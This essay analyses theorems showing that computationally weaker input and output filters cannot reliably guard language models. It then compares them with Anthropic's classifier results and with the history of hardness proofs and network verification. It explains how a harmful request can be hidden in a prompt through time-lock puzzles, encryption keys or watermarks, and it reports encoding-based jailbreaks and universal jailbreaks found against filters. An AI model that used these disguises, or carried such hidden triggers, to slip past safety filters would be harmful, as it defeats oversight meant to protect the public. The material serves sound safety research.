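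## Filters weaker than the model they guard

Because unlearning is unreliable, a developer may leave dangerous knowledge in a model and try to block requests for it. An input filter is a separate program that screens prompts before they reach the model, and an output filter screens answers before they reach the user. Most filters are small language models, which take little compute to run. When someone finds a new jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to break its safety rules, the developer can update the filter without retraining the model it guards.

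A filter that is smaller than the model it guards can also be exploited. *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) proved that for some models, every input filter that is much faster than the model fails. A user can hide a harmful request behind a long calculation that the model has time to do and the filter does not.

### The input-filter theorem

The theorem starts with an honest model M, a source G of innocent prompts, and a set of harmful requests. G stands for ordinary users, or some of them, and is itself a program that writes text. The order of the statement matters:

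1. Take any M, any G and any set of harmful requests that meet the conditions below.
2. There exist a modified model M′ and a prompt writer G′ that turns each harmful request into an innocent-looking prompt.
3. Every filter that is fast enough compared with M′ fails to tell the prompts of G′ from those of G.

A single pair of M′ and G′ therefore defeats all fast filters, including any designed against it. M′ responds to a disguised request almost exactly as M would respond to the request itself. M′ behaves just like M on nearly all prompts from G, so a developer who tested it on ordinary prompts would probably notice no difference. The theorem covers only filters that accept most of G's prompts, since a filter could otherwise succeed by rejecting everything.

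G must have high entropy, meaning that it makes many random choices as it writes. The disguise replaces those choices, so there must be enough of them to hold it. If the puzzle is based on a 2,048-bit number, two parts of the disguise alone take up about 4,000 bits. If G makes one bit's worth of random choice per word, a prompt needs more than 4,000 words to hold those two parts.

The harmful requests must also be sparse. M′ decodes every prompt it receives, and an innocent prompt decodes to a random message. If many possible messages were harmful requests, M′ would often misbehave with innocent users. Suppose hidden messages are 40 bits long, and about a million of the trillion possible messages are harmful. An innocent prompt then has about one chance in a million of decoding to a harmful message. If M′ has to try 100 possible decodings, the chance rises to about one in 10,000.

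In the formal theorem, the length of the hidden message grows only with the logarithm of the security parameter. A forty-bit message can hold only five typed characters, so it would have to be something like an entry number in a list of harmful requests. The proof allows M′ access to that list.

### A billion squarings against a million

The disguise uses the squaring puzzle described in the first section. With the primes 7 and 11, squaring the number 2 ten times modulo 77 gives 16. Someone who knows the primes can first reduce the exponent, 2^10, modulo 6 × 10 = 60. This leaves 4, and 2^4 is also 16.

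Suppose that M′ has time for a billion squarings modulo a 2,048-bit number and the filter has time for a million. The user who makes the puzzle knows the primes and needs only about 3,000 multiplications. If each operation takes a microsecond, the user needs 3 milliseconds, the filter has one second and M′ has about 17 minutes. The filter completes only a thousandth of the chain before its time runs out, and running copies of it in parallel would not help.

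The theorem does not guarantee the gap in this example. If the puzzle takes t squarings, the theorem covers filters whose running time grows more slowly than t^ε, for some unspecified constant ε below 1. A million is a billion to the power 2/3, so the example needs an ε of more than 2/3. If ε were 1/2, the theorem would cover only filters that can perform fewer than about 32,000 squarings. These figures also ignore the fact that the result is asymptotic.

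The proof also guarantees only that the filter's advantage is below 1 divided by some polynomial in the security parameter, so the advantage need not be negligible in the cryptographic sense. A filter with an advantage of one in 1,000 would be useless for judging a single prompt, but it could recognise someone who sent only disguised prompts after roughly a million of them.

Ball and colleagues defend the assumption of a gap between filter and model by noting that the largest Llama Guard, a series of filters from Meta, has about 12 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models. But the puzzle has to be solved in sequential steps, and the parameters in one layer of a network work in parallel. A model a hundred times larger may have only a few times as many layers, so reading a prompt once gives it only a few times as many sequential steps. A model gains many more steps if it writes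 out long reasoning before it answers, so the assumption fits reasoning models better than parameter counts suggest.

### How the puzzle hides in a prompt

Like the undetectable watermarks described earlier, the disguise replaces the random numbers that a program uses to choose its words. G′ runs the same program as G but takes these numbers from a string that contains the puzzle and an encrypted copy of the harmful request, with the puzzle's solution as the key. If the string looks random, the prompt reads like any other prompt from G, with no suspicious block of digits for a filter to notice.

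M′ has to recover the string from the prompt, which it cannot do if the prompt was sampled in the ordinary way. Suppose the next word is "the" with probability 3/4 and "a" with probability 1/4. The program can decide with two coin tosses, where one of the four outcomes gives "a" and the other three give "the". A reader who sees "the" cannot tell which of the three outcomes occurred. Ball and colleagues' method uses this leftover choice among three outcomes to help pick the word after it, so a reader who knows G can eventually work out the tosses from the text.

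The puzzle must also look random, but products of two large primes are rare among numbers of their size. G′ therefore includes only a scrambled and slightly shortened form of the product. M′ works out which numbers could have produced that form and tries the puzzle with each.

Anyone with a filter that recognised disguised prompts could use it to test for puzzle strings, by feeding a string to G in place of its random numbers and running the filter on the resulting prompt. Such a test would contradict the assumption that nobody can shortcut the squarings.

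This assumption is stronger than the existence of one-way functions. Ananth and Lin (2026), in *Quantum Time-Lock Puzzles in the Quantum Random Oracle Model*, note that time-lock puzzles are impossible in the classical random oracle model, where cryptographers can build only on an ideal hash function. They avoid this limit by making the puzzle a quantum state, which a text prompt cannot contain. Other researchers have built ordinary time-lock puzzles from a version of LWE, which may resist quantum computers. But the formal filter theorem covers only the squaring puzzle. The main text of the paper that proves the theorem says any time-lock puzzle can easily be made to look random, but the appendix leaves open whether the theorem extends to other puzzles.

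### Secret and public keys

A filter can fail even if it is as fast as M′, provided M′ holds a key. In one variant of the theorem, M′ and G′ share a secret key. G′ encrypts the harmful request and uses the result as its random numbers, and M′ decrypts it. This requires only that one-way functions exist. Another variant assumes public-key encryption. Anyone can encrypt a request with M′'s public key, but only M′ can decrypt it. This works even if the filter has the public key.

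These variants are stronger because M′ is hardly slower than M, the hidden request can be long, and the filter's advantage is negligible. The filter fails even if it runs much longer than the model, as long as its running time is polynomial.

However, the key variants require someone to give M′ a key in advance, and in the first variant the user needs it too. In the puzzle version, any user who knows the method can trigger M′ without a key. The key variants are in effect backdoors, much like the signature backdoor of 2022. Anyone with the weights of M′ could search them for the decryption key. Ball and colleagues conclude that government auditors should have access to a model's internals, including its weights.

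### Output filters and a constructed measure of harm

In the input-filter theorem, M′ answers the disguised request in plain text, so a competent output filter could still block the answer. Ball and colleagues prove a separate theorem for output filters, which covers harm that is hard to recognise. They concede that output filters are trivial to build when harmful answers are easy to recognise.

The theorem starts with a model M, a prompt x, and a measure H of how harmful any text is. It constructs a new model M′ and a new measure H′. M′ hides a harmful message in its answer, as G′ hides one in a prompt, and the answer looks to a filter like one of M's ordinary answers to x. H′ recovers the random numbers from the answer, solves the puzzle, and rates the answer by the hidden message. H′ almost always agrees with H on M's ordinary answers to x.

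Here the filter can fail even if it runs for longer than the model. M′ only has to make the puzzle, which is quick, and only H′ has to solve it. The proof lets H′ take exponential time because Ball and colleagues think of it as the outside world, where it eventually becomes clear how much harm a text does.

This result is hard to match to a real harm. The message hidden in the answer can do harm only if some reader can solve the puzzle, and a filter with the same amount of time could solve it too. The proof also works with easier puzzles, and then supports the more realistic claim that a filter can miss something that a reader who spends more time will decode.

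Ball and colleagues give a business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain clients as an example of hard-to-recognise harm. A filter may well misjudge such a plan, but the theorem does not show that judging it is as hard as solving a puzzle.

### Filters that rewrite prompts

A filter could also defeat the puzzle disguise without detecting it, by rewriting every prompt before passing it on. M′ can recover the random numbers only from the exact text, and changing an early word would usually garble most of what it recovers.

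Ball and colleagues' theorem on rewriting therefore uses a watermark instead of a puzzle. G′ and M′ share a secret key, and G′ writes prompts with a watermark that is undetectable without the key. M′ gives a harmful answer when it detects the watermark and otherwise behaves like M. If the watermark survives a certain class of edits, an efficient filter limited to those edits can make the prompt safe only by rejecting it, and it would then have to reject innocent prompts equally often.

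The theorem's strength depends on how robust the watermark is, and the provably robust watermarks described earlier survive only when edits change a small share of a realistic text. A filter that paraphrased whole prompts would exceed that limit. It might also lose details that honest users care about, and the theorem does not account for that loss.

| Theorem | Assumption | Shared secret | Filters that fail |
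|---|---|---|---|
| Input, puzzle | Squaring has no shortcut | None | Those much faster than the model |
| Input, secret key | One-way functions exist | User and model | All polynomial-time filters |
| Input, public key | Public-key encryption exists | None, but the model holds a private key | All polynomial-time filters |
| Output | Squaring has no shortcut | None | Those much faster than the harmfulness measure |
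| Rewriting | A robust, undetectable watermark exists | User and model | Polynomial-time filters limited to edits the watermark survives |

Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, asked whether a defender can ever correct the effect of a bad input without being able to detect it. In their setting, an honest trainer builds a model from K examples, and an attacker looks for an input that the model gets wrong. A detector has to flag that input, while a mitigator may instead answer it correctly.

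For classification, where each input has one right answer, a defender can find the right answers if and only if they can flag the inputs the model gets wrong. A defender who can find the right answers can compare them with the model's and flag any input where they differ. This comparison fails for generated text, because two good answers to the same question usually differ.

Gluch and Goldwasser constructed a generative task in which a defender can mitigate an attack but can't detect it. Each input has a difficulty level, and a right answer to an input of level k is another input of level k + √k or higher. A model trained on K examples can handle levels up to about K. The attacker starts with an easy input and keeps feeding the model its own answers until an input is too difficult for it. Encryption hides the levels, so no efficient detector can spot the difficult input. But a mitigator can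 answer it after collecting about √K fresh examples. With K = 10,000, that is around 100, ignoring constant factors.

The proof assumes several advanced cryptographic tools, including encryption that allows calculations on encrypted data. It covers only one artificial task and measures resources in training examples, not computing time. The result does not conflict with the theorem on rewriting, because Gluch and Goldwasser's trainer is honest, while M′ is malicious. Still, it gives a reason to look at defences that produce a fresh answer instead of only accepting or rejecting a prompt.

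### Whether the theorem applies to deployed models

As the first section mentioned, Marinov and Fitzgerald warn that the input-filter theorem does not show that any particular deployed model can be broken. Their notes record a lecture by Greg Gluch, who coauthored the theorem, so the disagreement is about what the theorem means in practice, not whether it is correct. M′ contains a routine that recovers random numbers, solves a puzzle and follows the hidden message. There is no obvious reason why ordinary training would produce such a routine.

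In the conference paper, Ball and colleagues answer this objection by arguing that an outside body may have to filter a model without access to its internals, so the filter has to work for every model. To prove that no fast filter can do this, they need only one model for which all fast filters fail.

This is a good reply if a regulator wants to certify one filter for models that it cannot inspect, or if a customer distrusts the company that supplied a model. But a developer who filters its own model has a much easier task, because it needs a filter for that model only, knows how it trained the model, and has the weights. The theorem does not show that this developer will fail.

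In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, an earlier version of the paper, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) conceded that their constructed model may be contrived. But they argued that attackers have exploited flaws that once seemed artificial, such as the one behind a 2016 theft of over $60 million on the Ethereum blockchain. They also cited evidence that language models sometimes behave differently in training and in deployment. This evidence makes hidden modes of behaviour more plausible in general, but they acknowledge in the conference version that it does not match the construction in the proof.

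Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) says the results "should always hold for any filter-based alignment system", including future ones. The theorem shows only that for every fast filter there is a model it cannot protect, but the article claims that every model with a filter is vulnerable. The article also describes a user who submits the puzzle as the seed, the number from which a model generates its random choices. This would work only on a model built to read its seed as a message, which ordinary models do not do.

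Gluch told the magazine that the result shows one cannot align language models from outside without understanding how they work inside. He is right if the method has to work for every possible model.

Ball and colleagues also use their theorems to criticise a proposal by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues for a "Scientist AI", a system that explains and predicts but pursues no goals. Bengio and colleagues suggest using it to monitor more dangerous AI agents, among other things. Ball and colleagues argue that it could not reliably block all harmful prompts if it were weaker than the agent. If it were equally capable, they see little reason to use the untrusted agent at all. Marinov and Fitzgerald give a similar reason for studying only weak filters. But a filter can be as large as the model without being able to replace it, because a program trained only to accept or reject text cannot write a useful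 answer.

### The experiment with two small filters

The conference paper includes an experiment meant to show that the theory is relevant to real filters. Ball and colleagues gave 1,097 jailbreak prompts to two filters, Llama Guard 2 (8 billion parameters) and ShieldGemma (2 billion). They then encoded the same prompts in five simple ways.

| Filter | Unmodified prompts missed (%) | Encoded prompts missed (%), range over five encodings |
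|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 2 | 34.4 | 66.2 to 88.1 |
| ShieldGemma | 79.5 | 78.4 to 92.0 |

ShieldGemma missed most of the prompts even without encoding. Encoding raised its miss rate by at most 12.5 percentage points, and one encoding slightly lowered it. Ordinary classification errors therefore explain most of its failures. Encoding affected Llama Guard much more, but that filter also missed a third of the unmodified prompts.

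The increase is also weak evidence for the theorem's mechanism, because the filters did not need to decode anything to see the harmful request. In the encoded tests, each filter judged a whole conversation that included the decoded prompt in plain text. The added text around the request may have misled the filters, which would be a problem of training rather than computing time.

The team also gave three language models the unmodified prompts that the filters had let through, then screened the answers with the same filters. Between 59 and 90 percent of these answers passed. Two of the three models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, were smaller than the Llama Guard filter. The paper does not report how often the filters rejected harmless prompts, which matters because any filter can catch more attacks by rejecting more of everything.

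Ball and colleagues then tried encoded prompts on a larger commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. They tested 60 prompts but don't report an overall success rate, and they give only two examples in which the encoded prompt succeeded where the plain one had failed. One of the two answers was general advice on football betting. Other researchers have got past the safeguards of several commercial chatbots by disguising harmful requests.

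### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Stronger filters have done much better. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes filters that Anthropic trained to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A language model generates the training examples from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. One classifier reads the prompt, and another reads the answer as the guarded model writes it and can stop it partway through.

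Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all forbidden questions in a field. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more looking for one that worked on ten test questions. None of their 113 reports answered all ten with even half the detail that an unguarded model gives, and none answered more than five in full detail. One report initially seemed to succeed only because a software error let through up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier flagged the response.

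This prototype was impractical because it refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic. Its classifiers were also versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model they guarded, so the test provides little evidence about filters weaker than the model.

The next version used a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to guard Sonnet against requests about chemical weapons. In automated tests, the share of jailbreaks that succeeded fell from 86 to 4.4 percent. The classifiers increased computation by 23.7 percent. They also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations. When Anthropic applied the same method to the broader set of rules from the first test, the false-positive rate was higher, at about 1.74 percent.

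Sharma and colleagues also trained classifiers of five sizes and found that larger ones were consistently more robust. This fits the theorem's general point that stronger filters are better, but larger models do better at most classification tasks, including those where nothing has been hidden.

In February 2025 Anthropic opened a guarded model to the public for a week. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got through all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a clearly universal jailbreak. People therefore found a way past the filter in an honestly trained model, without the theorem's special construction.

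The test was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants when an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to test the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could update them after a successful attack. A separate proof, which adapts Gödel's reasoning about the limits of mathematics, shows that no fixed set of guardrails is robust against every prompt from an adaptive attacker. NIST, the US standards agency, therefore recommends continuous monitoring and updating.

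### Filters that use the model's own activations

In January 2026 Anthropic described a successor to the old filters in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026). The paper found that attackers could get past the old filters by spreading a request over many harmless-looking pieces, or by making the model answer in coded language. The new system replaces the separate input classifier with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the prompt. A scattered request often becomes recognisable once the model starts to put the pieces together in its answer, so the filter can benefit from decoding that the model has already done.

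The exchange classifier took a lot of compute, so later versions use a first stage that takes little compute to select suspicious conversations for closer examination. In the table, a high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| System | Computing cost (old system = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Production traffic refused (%) |
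|---|---|---|---|
| Old input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038 |
| Two stages, both separate models | 28 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036 |
| Two stages, with activation probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050 |

The cost fell sharply, but there is only weak evidence that the last system is also more robust. At the old system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 vulnerabilities, and finding one or none would happen by chance about one time in nine. The tests also used different models, and Anthropic changed the questions and rewards between some of them.

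Testers spent about 1,700 hours on the last system without finding a universal jailbreak. Nobody in the bounty programme had found a fully detailed one for the earlier two-stage system either, but experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it with considerable effort and automated tools.

The refusal figures come from real traffic and include any harmful requests the filter correctly blocked, so the last system refused at most 0.05 percent of harmless queries. Scientists may see more refusals than other users because the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

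The first stage of the last system is a linear probe, which calculates a weighted sum of the guarded model's activations after each token. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that for a model with 27 billion parameters, a probe on every layer needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate filter with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations, some 20,000 times as many. On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier tests, the probe was almost as robust as a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The two also tended to make different mistakes, so combining them worked better than using either alone. In production, the probe sends about 5.5 percent of traffic to the second stage, which combines both scores.

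The input-filter theorem does not rule out such a probe, because it covers only filters that read the prompt and have no access to the model's internals while it runs. M′ first solves the puzzle and then runs M on the hidden request. A probe on M's activations would therefore have access to M's processing of the decoded request without doing any of the squarings itself. The probe might still miss M′, since whoever built M′ could also try to disguise its activations.

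Anthropic's last system weakens Ball and colleagues' conclusion that developers must devote at least as much computing power to safety as to capability. The system gets most of its information from calculations the guarded model performs anyway, and it uses far less computing power than the filters it replaced. Ball and colleagues' requirement may still hold for a filter that has to handle any model from the outside.

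Real models also answer disguised requests less accurately, whereas in the theorem M′ answers a hidden request just as well as M answers an open one. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions under two of the attacks that had beaten the old filters. Its accuracy fell from 74 percent to 49 percent with one and to 32 percent with the other. Such answers would be much less useful to an attacker who needs many correct steps in a row, though the difference between the two attacks suggests that better disguises may reduce accuracy less.

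## How well earlier hardness results predicted practice

Computer scientists have been proving problems hard for more than fifty years, so many of their theorems can be compared with what happened afterwards. The most common inference is that NP-complete problems can't feasibly be solved, and it has a poor record of predicting practice. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in the class, and a fast algorithm for one of them would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. Nobody knows such an algorithm, so people often consider these problems intractable, as Hamilton, Yadav and colleagues (2026) note in *Computational foundations of the human world*.

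### Worst cases that rarely occurred

Linear programming means finding the best value of a linear quantity under linear constraints, such as the cheapest diet with enough of every nutrient. The constraints define a many-sided solid. The simplex method, which George Dantzig devised in 1947, moves along the edges of this solid from corner to corner, improving the value as it goes. In 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty constructed distorted cubes on which the method visits every corner. With 50 variables there are 2^50 corners, and a computer taking a million steps a second would need about 36 years to visit them all. Meanwhile, companies were using the method on much larger problems, and it typically finished after a few steps per constraint.

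Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng explained this in 2001 with smoothed analysis. In their model, an adversary chooses a linear program, and then every number in it receives a small random Gaussian error with standard deviation σ. They proved that the expected number of steps for a version of the simplex method is then polynomial in the size of the problem and in 1/σ. The bad cases are so isolated that small random errors, which real data contain, almost always turn them into easier ones. But the guarantee does not cover an adversary who sets the final numbers exactly, as a malicious trainer can do with a model's weights.

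Klee and Minty's examples were also hard for only one algorithm. In 1979 Leonid Khachiyan showed that a different algorithm solves every linear program in polynomial time.

Satisfiability was the first problem proved NP-complete, but engineers use solvers for it to check chips and software, sometimes with millions of variables. The task is to make each variable true or false so that every clause in a formula holds. Since the late 1990s, when a set of choices fails, solvers have worked out which of them caused the conflict and added a clause that forbids that combination. Formulas that come from circuits also have a lot of structure, so a few choices often settle thousands of others.

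Random formulas lack this structure. In random 3-SAT, each clause contains three variables picked by chance, each negated with probability one half. A clause rules out one eighth of all assignments, so a formula with n variables and m clauses has on average 2^n × (7/8)^m solutions. This average falls below 1 at about 5.19 clauses per variable, but most formulas lose their last solution at about 4.27, because a few formulas with very many solutions raise the average. Solvers usually find a solution quickly when the ratio is well below 4.27, and they refute formulas faster when it is well above. Near 4.27, they struggle to refute formulas with only several hundred variables. OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis does not help at such sizes.

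Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved in 1988 that training a neural network with three nodes is NP-complete. The network has two hidden nodes and one output node, and each outputs yes if a weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold. The task is to decide whether any weights exactly reproduce the labels of a given set of examples. Later work, which *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) cites, proved the stronger result that training neural networks is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers.

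Gradient descent now trains networks with hundreds of billions of weights, but it does not solve Blum and Rivest's problem. Developers can accept an imperfect fit, and they choose the network themselves, usually one with many more weights than the task needs. Their data also do not encode an NP-complete problem. Blum and Rivest anticipated part of this when they described a case in which training is hard for one network but easy for a more powerful one, and stressed the importance of choosing a suitable network.

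Cryptographic hardness has been a better guide to what networks can learn. If the examples are inputs and outputs of a good cipher with a secret key, no efficient learner can predict new outputs, whatever network it uses, and nobody is known to have trained a network that can. Gradient descent also fails on an apparently simpler task, learning the parity of a secret random subset of a few dozen inputs. Gaussian elimination solves this task immediately, so the failure of a popular method is weak evidence that a problem is hard.

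### Verifying neural networks

The closest precedent for the alignment theorems is neural-network verification, where a defender has the whole network and wants a guarantee about it. *Reluplex* (2017), by Guy Katz and colleagues, proves that it is NP-complete to decide whether some input within given linear limits leads a network of ReLU nodes to produce an output within other linear limits. The output limits can describe the outputs to avoid.

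The proof turns a 3-SAT formula into a network, with 1 for true and 0 for false. For the clause "a or b or c", the network computes 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c), which is 0 if all three are false and 1 otherwise. The network adds these results to count the true clauses, and extra nodes rule out inputs between 0 and 1. The formula has a solution exactly when some permitted input makes this count equal the number of clauses.

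Each ReLU node either passes its input on unchanged or outputs zero. Once the state of every node is fixed, the network is linear and the question is easy. But 300 nodes have 2^300 (about 2 × 10^90) possible combinations of states.

Modern verifiers avoid most of these combinations by calculating bounds on what each layer can output. Suppose a network takes a number x between −1 and 1 and outputs ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and the verifier has to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5. Each node's output is between 0 and 1, so simple interval bounds only show that the total is at most 2. Linear bounds are tighter here because they depend on x. On this range, ReLU(x) is at most (1 + x)/2 and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. These add up to 1, which proves the property.

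If the linear bounds are still too loose, the verifier splits the problem and bounds each part separately, a method called branch and bound. Here it could split once at x = 0, which settles both nodes. One node is off in each half, so even interval bounds give 1. In a larger network, many nodes never switch within a small region of inputs, so the verifier does not have to split on them.

Katz and colleagues tested their verifier on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks with 300 nodes each that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions. Some checks took days and some never finished. By 2025, three tools could each complete all 186 checks with a limit of 116 seconds per check, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The table shows other results from the competition for the winning tool, α,β-CROWN.

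| Networks | Number of weights | Checks completed |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Random 3-SAT formulas written as networks | 100 to 35,000 | 100 of 100 |
| Classifiers of encoded sentences | 4,000 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 of 18 |
| Image classifier for Tiny ImageNet | 3.6 million | 175 of 200 |
| Image classifiers for CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 129 of 200 |
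| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 125 of 200 |

The organisers of the last three tests removed the checks that a basic verifier could complete, so the failure rates are higher than they would be for ordinary checks. Even so, network size was clearly not the main obstacle. The VGG-16 network has about 2,000 times as many weights as the transformers, but some of its checks let only a single pixel vary, while the transformer checks let every pixel vary slightly. Transformers also combine numbers in ways that are harder to bound than ReLU.

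The 3-SAT networks use much the same construction as the hardness proof. Three of the seven tools, including α,β-CROWN, solved all of them, while the other four solved between 10 and 59 percent. The formulas have at most 100 variables, which an ordinary satisfiability solver handles easily, so the perfect scores are consistent with the theorem.

In the latest competition, α,β-CROWN completed 3,164 of 3,373 checks in the main track, or 94 percent, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108.

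Kaulen also ran a larger test on six image classifiers he had trained to be easy to verify. Of 60,000 checks, 2,994 were unfinished after 1,000 seconds. The unfinished share was 6.6 percent for one CIFAR-10 network and 14.3 percent for a wider version of it. Training for verifiability also reduces accuracy. The wider network labelled 85 percent of ordinary images correctly, and the tool could certify its answer for only 60 percent. When the permitted change to each pixel was four times as large, these figures fell to 58 and 35 percent.

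A developer can also make verification harder on purpose. A program called ReluSplitter rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but more of its nodes can switch on or off. In a 2025 test that mixed original and rewritten networks, the verifier α,β-CROWN completed 78 percent of the checks, and the next best tool completed 35 percent.

Anyone who concluded from the 2017 theorem that networks with a few hundred nodes would stay out of reach was wrong within a few years, but the theorem itself sets no size at which verification becomes infeasible. If every additional undecided node doubles the work, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only ten more of them, and better bounds help mainly by leaving fewer nodes undecided. The remaining timeouts are consistent with such exponential growth but don't prove it, since a better method could remove many of them too.

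These successes provide little evidence about language models. In the sentence test, a language model first turned each sentence into a list of numbers, and the tools verified only the tiny classifier that took those numbers as input. Most image checks cover only small changes to one picture. Even those guarantees usually assume exact arithmetic, but real processors round. Ladner and colleagues had to change their rules because some counterexamples depended on rounding.

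### Claims that nobody can verify alignment

Several papers extend such results to alignment in general. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) summarises a proof by Ayushi Agarwal (2026) that it is NP-hard to decide whether a feed-forward network has a given nontrivial alignment property on all inputs, and that the problem is undecidable for systems that can run any program. Undecidable means that no algorithm always gives the right answer, however long it runs.

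*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) derives undecidability from Rice's theorem of 1953. The theorem shows that no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

Both results are about methods that have to work for every system. Software engineers have worked within the limits of Rice's theorem for decades. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues completed a proof that seL4, an operating system core of about 8,700 lines of code, does what its specification requires. The proof took roughly 20 person-years, even though they needed it for only one program and could design that program to make the proof easier.

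Restricting the system can remove undecidability. A model that accepts at most 1,000 tokens has a finite number of possible prompts, so a verifier could in principle try them all. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are about 10^5000 prompts of full length. Melo and colleagues (2025) proposed building only finite systems that are certain to halt, but Gumbau Mezquita objects that checking such a system, though decidable, may still take far too long. *Iterated Narrow Networks* shows that for small ReLU networks that repeatedly process their own output, the difficulty of verification rises from NP to the level of the undecidable halting problem as the limit on repetitions is relaxed.

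Gumbau Mezquita also proves that no algorithm can tell, for every system that rewrites itself, whether a certified property will survive the next change. This rules out a permanent certificate, but a developer who can keep the versions simple enough could still check each new one before it runs.

Restricting the property can also help. Großmann mentions that checking systems against formulas of temporal logic, which describe how a system may behave over time, is PSPACE-complete, and such problems are believed to be harder than those in NP. Yet engineers have used such checks successfully for decades, as Yao (2025) acknowledges in *The Alignment Trap*.

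Yao proves that verifying perfect safety is coNP-complete, which means that a counterexample is easy to check but a proof of safety may not be. The proof converts a logical formula into a policy that is safe exactly when the formula is always true. Yao extends this to policies that may fail on a share ε of inputs, but only if ε is smaller than the smallest possible nonzero failure rate, which is 2^-m for m equally likely yes-or-no inputs. A tolerance that small allows no failures, so the extension adds very little.

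Yao nevertheless argues that a practical requirement of one failure in a billion falls in the intractable range. In the setting just described, the theorem covers this tolerance only when m is at most 29. There are then at most about 540 million possible inputs, and a computer could try them all. For larger m, about 4.6 billion random tests without a failure would give 99 percent confidence that the failure rate is below one in a billion. This would take a lot of compute for a large model, but the amount does not grow exponentially with m. Random tests would still miss a rare trigger that someone chose on purpose. Yao also expects advanced AI systems to seek out rare failures themselves, which is a claim about whether real systems reach the worst case.

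Großmann concedes that some restricted systems and properties may be easy to verify. His other objection is harder to address by restricting the system, because verifiers need a precise property and people disagree about which values an AI system should follow. The competitions state properties as inequalities between numbers, and nobody knows how to write "does not deceive its users" in that form.

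### Cryptography: good assumptions and bad dates

Cryptographers learned early that a cipher based on an NP-complete problem can still be breakable. In 1978 Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman published a cipher based on the knapsack problem, the problem of finding the numbers in a list that add up to a given total. The general problem is NP-complete, but the cipher used lists with a hidden structure so that the key holder could decrypt. In 1982 Adi Shamir found a fast way to solve the problem for those lists.

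RSA encryption relies on the difficulty of factoring the product of two large random primes. Nobody has proved that factoring is NP-complete, and most researchers doubt that it is. Even so, after almost fifty years there is no publicly known polynomial-time method for ordinary computers. Newer assumptions have sometimes failed. SIKE, a candidate for protecting data from quantum computers, relied on maps between elliptic curves. In 2022, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke one version in about an hour on a single processor core.

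Estimates of which cryptographic key sizes are safe have held up less well than the hardness assumptions behind them. In 1977 Rivest estimated that factoring a 129-digit number would take 40 quadrillion years. Volunteers factored it in 1994 after about eight months of computing, largely thanks to better algorithms.

The public record for RSA challenge numbers then rose slowly to 829 bits by 2020 and stayed there until September 2026. On 3 September Eric Lu of the company Cognition factored an 862-bit number, and 16 days later Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit one. According to *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (PostQuantum.com, 2026), they used AI coding agents to adapt existing open-source software to graphics processors, and ran it on idle machines. Weis said that many organisations with large numbers of these processors could now break 1,024-bit keys.

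The usual formula for the best known factoring method supports him. Without its lower-order terms, the formula implies that factoring a 1,024-bit number takes about 30 times as much work as factoring an 896-bit one, and that a 2,048-bit number takes about a billion times as much as a 1,024-bit one. The factoring records therefore threaten old key sizes rather than RSA itself.

Rivest also set a time-lock puzzle, LCS35, in 1999. It required about 80 trillion successive squarings modulo a 2,048-bit number, which he expected to take 35 years, allowing for faster computers. Bernard Fabrot, a programmer, solved it in April 2019 after three and a half years of computing on an ordinary desktop. A team led by Simon Peffers was then about to finish a two-month run on specialised hardware.

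Neither of them found a shortcut, so the assumption that the squarings have to be done in sequence still stands. But the forecast of how fast a machine could do them was badly wrong. Rivest's schedule implies an average of about 72,000 squarings a second over the 35 years, and Fabrot's computer did ten times that many.

### A limit that people only believed in

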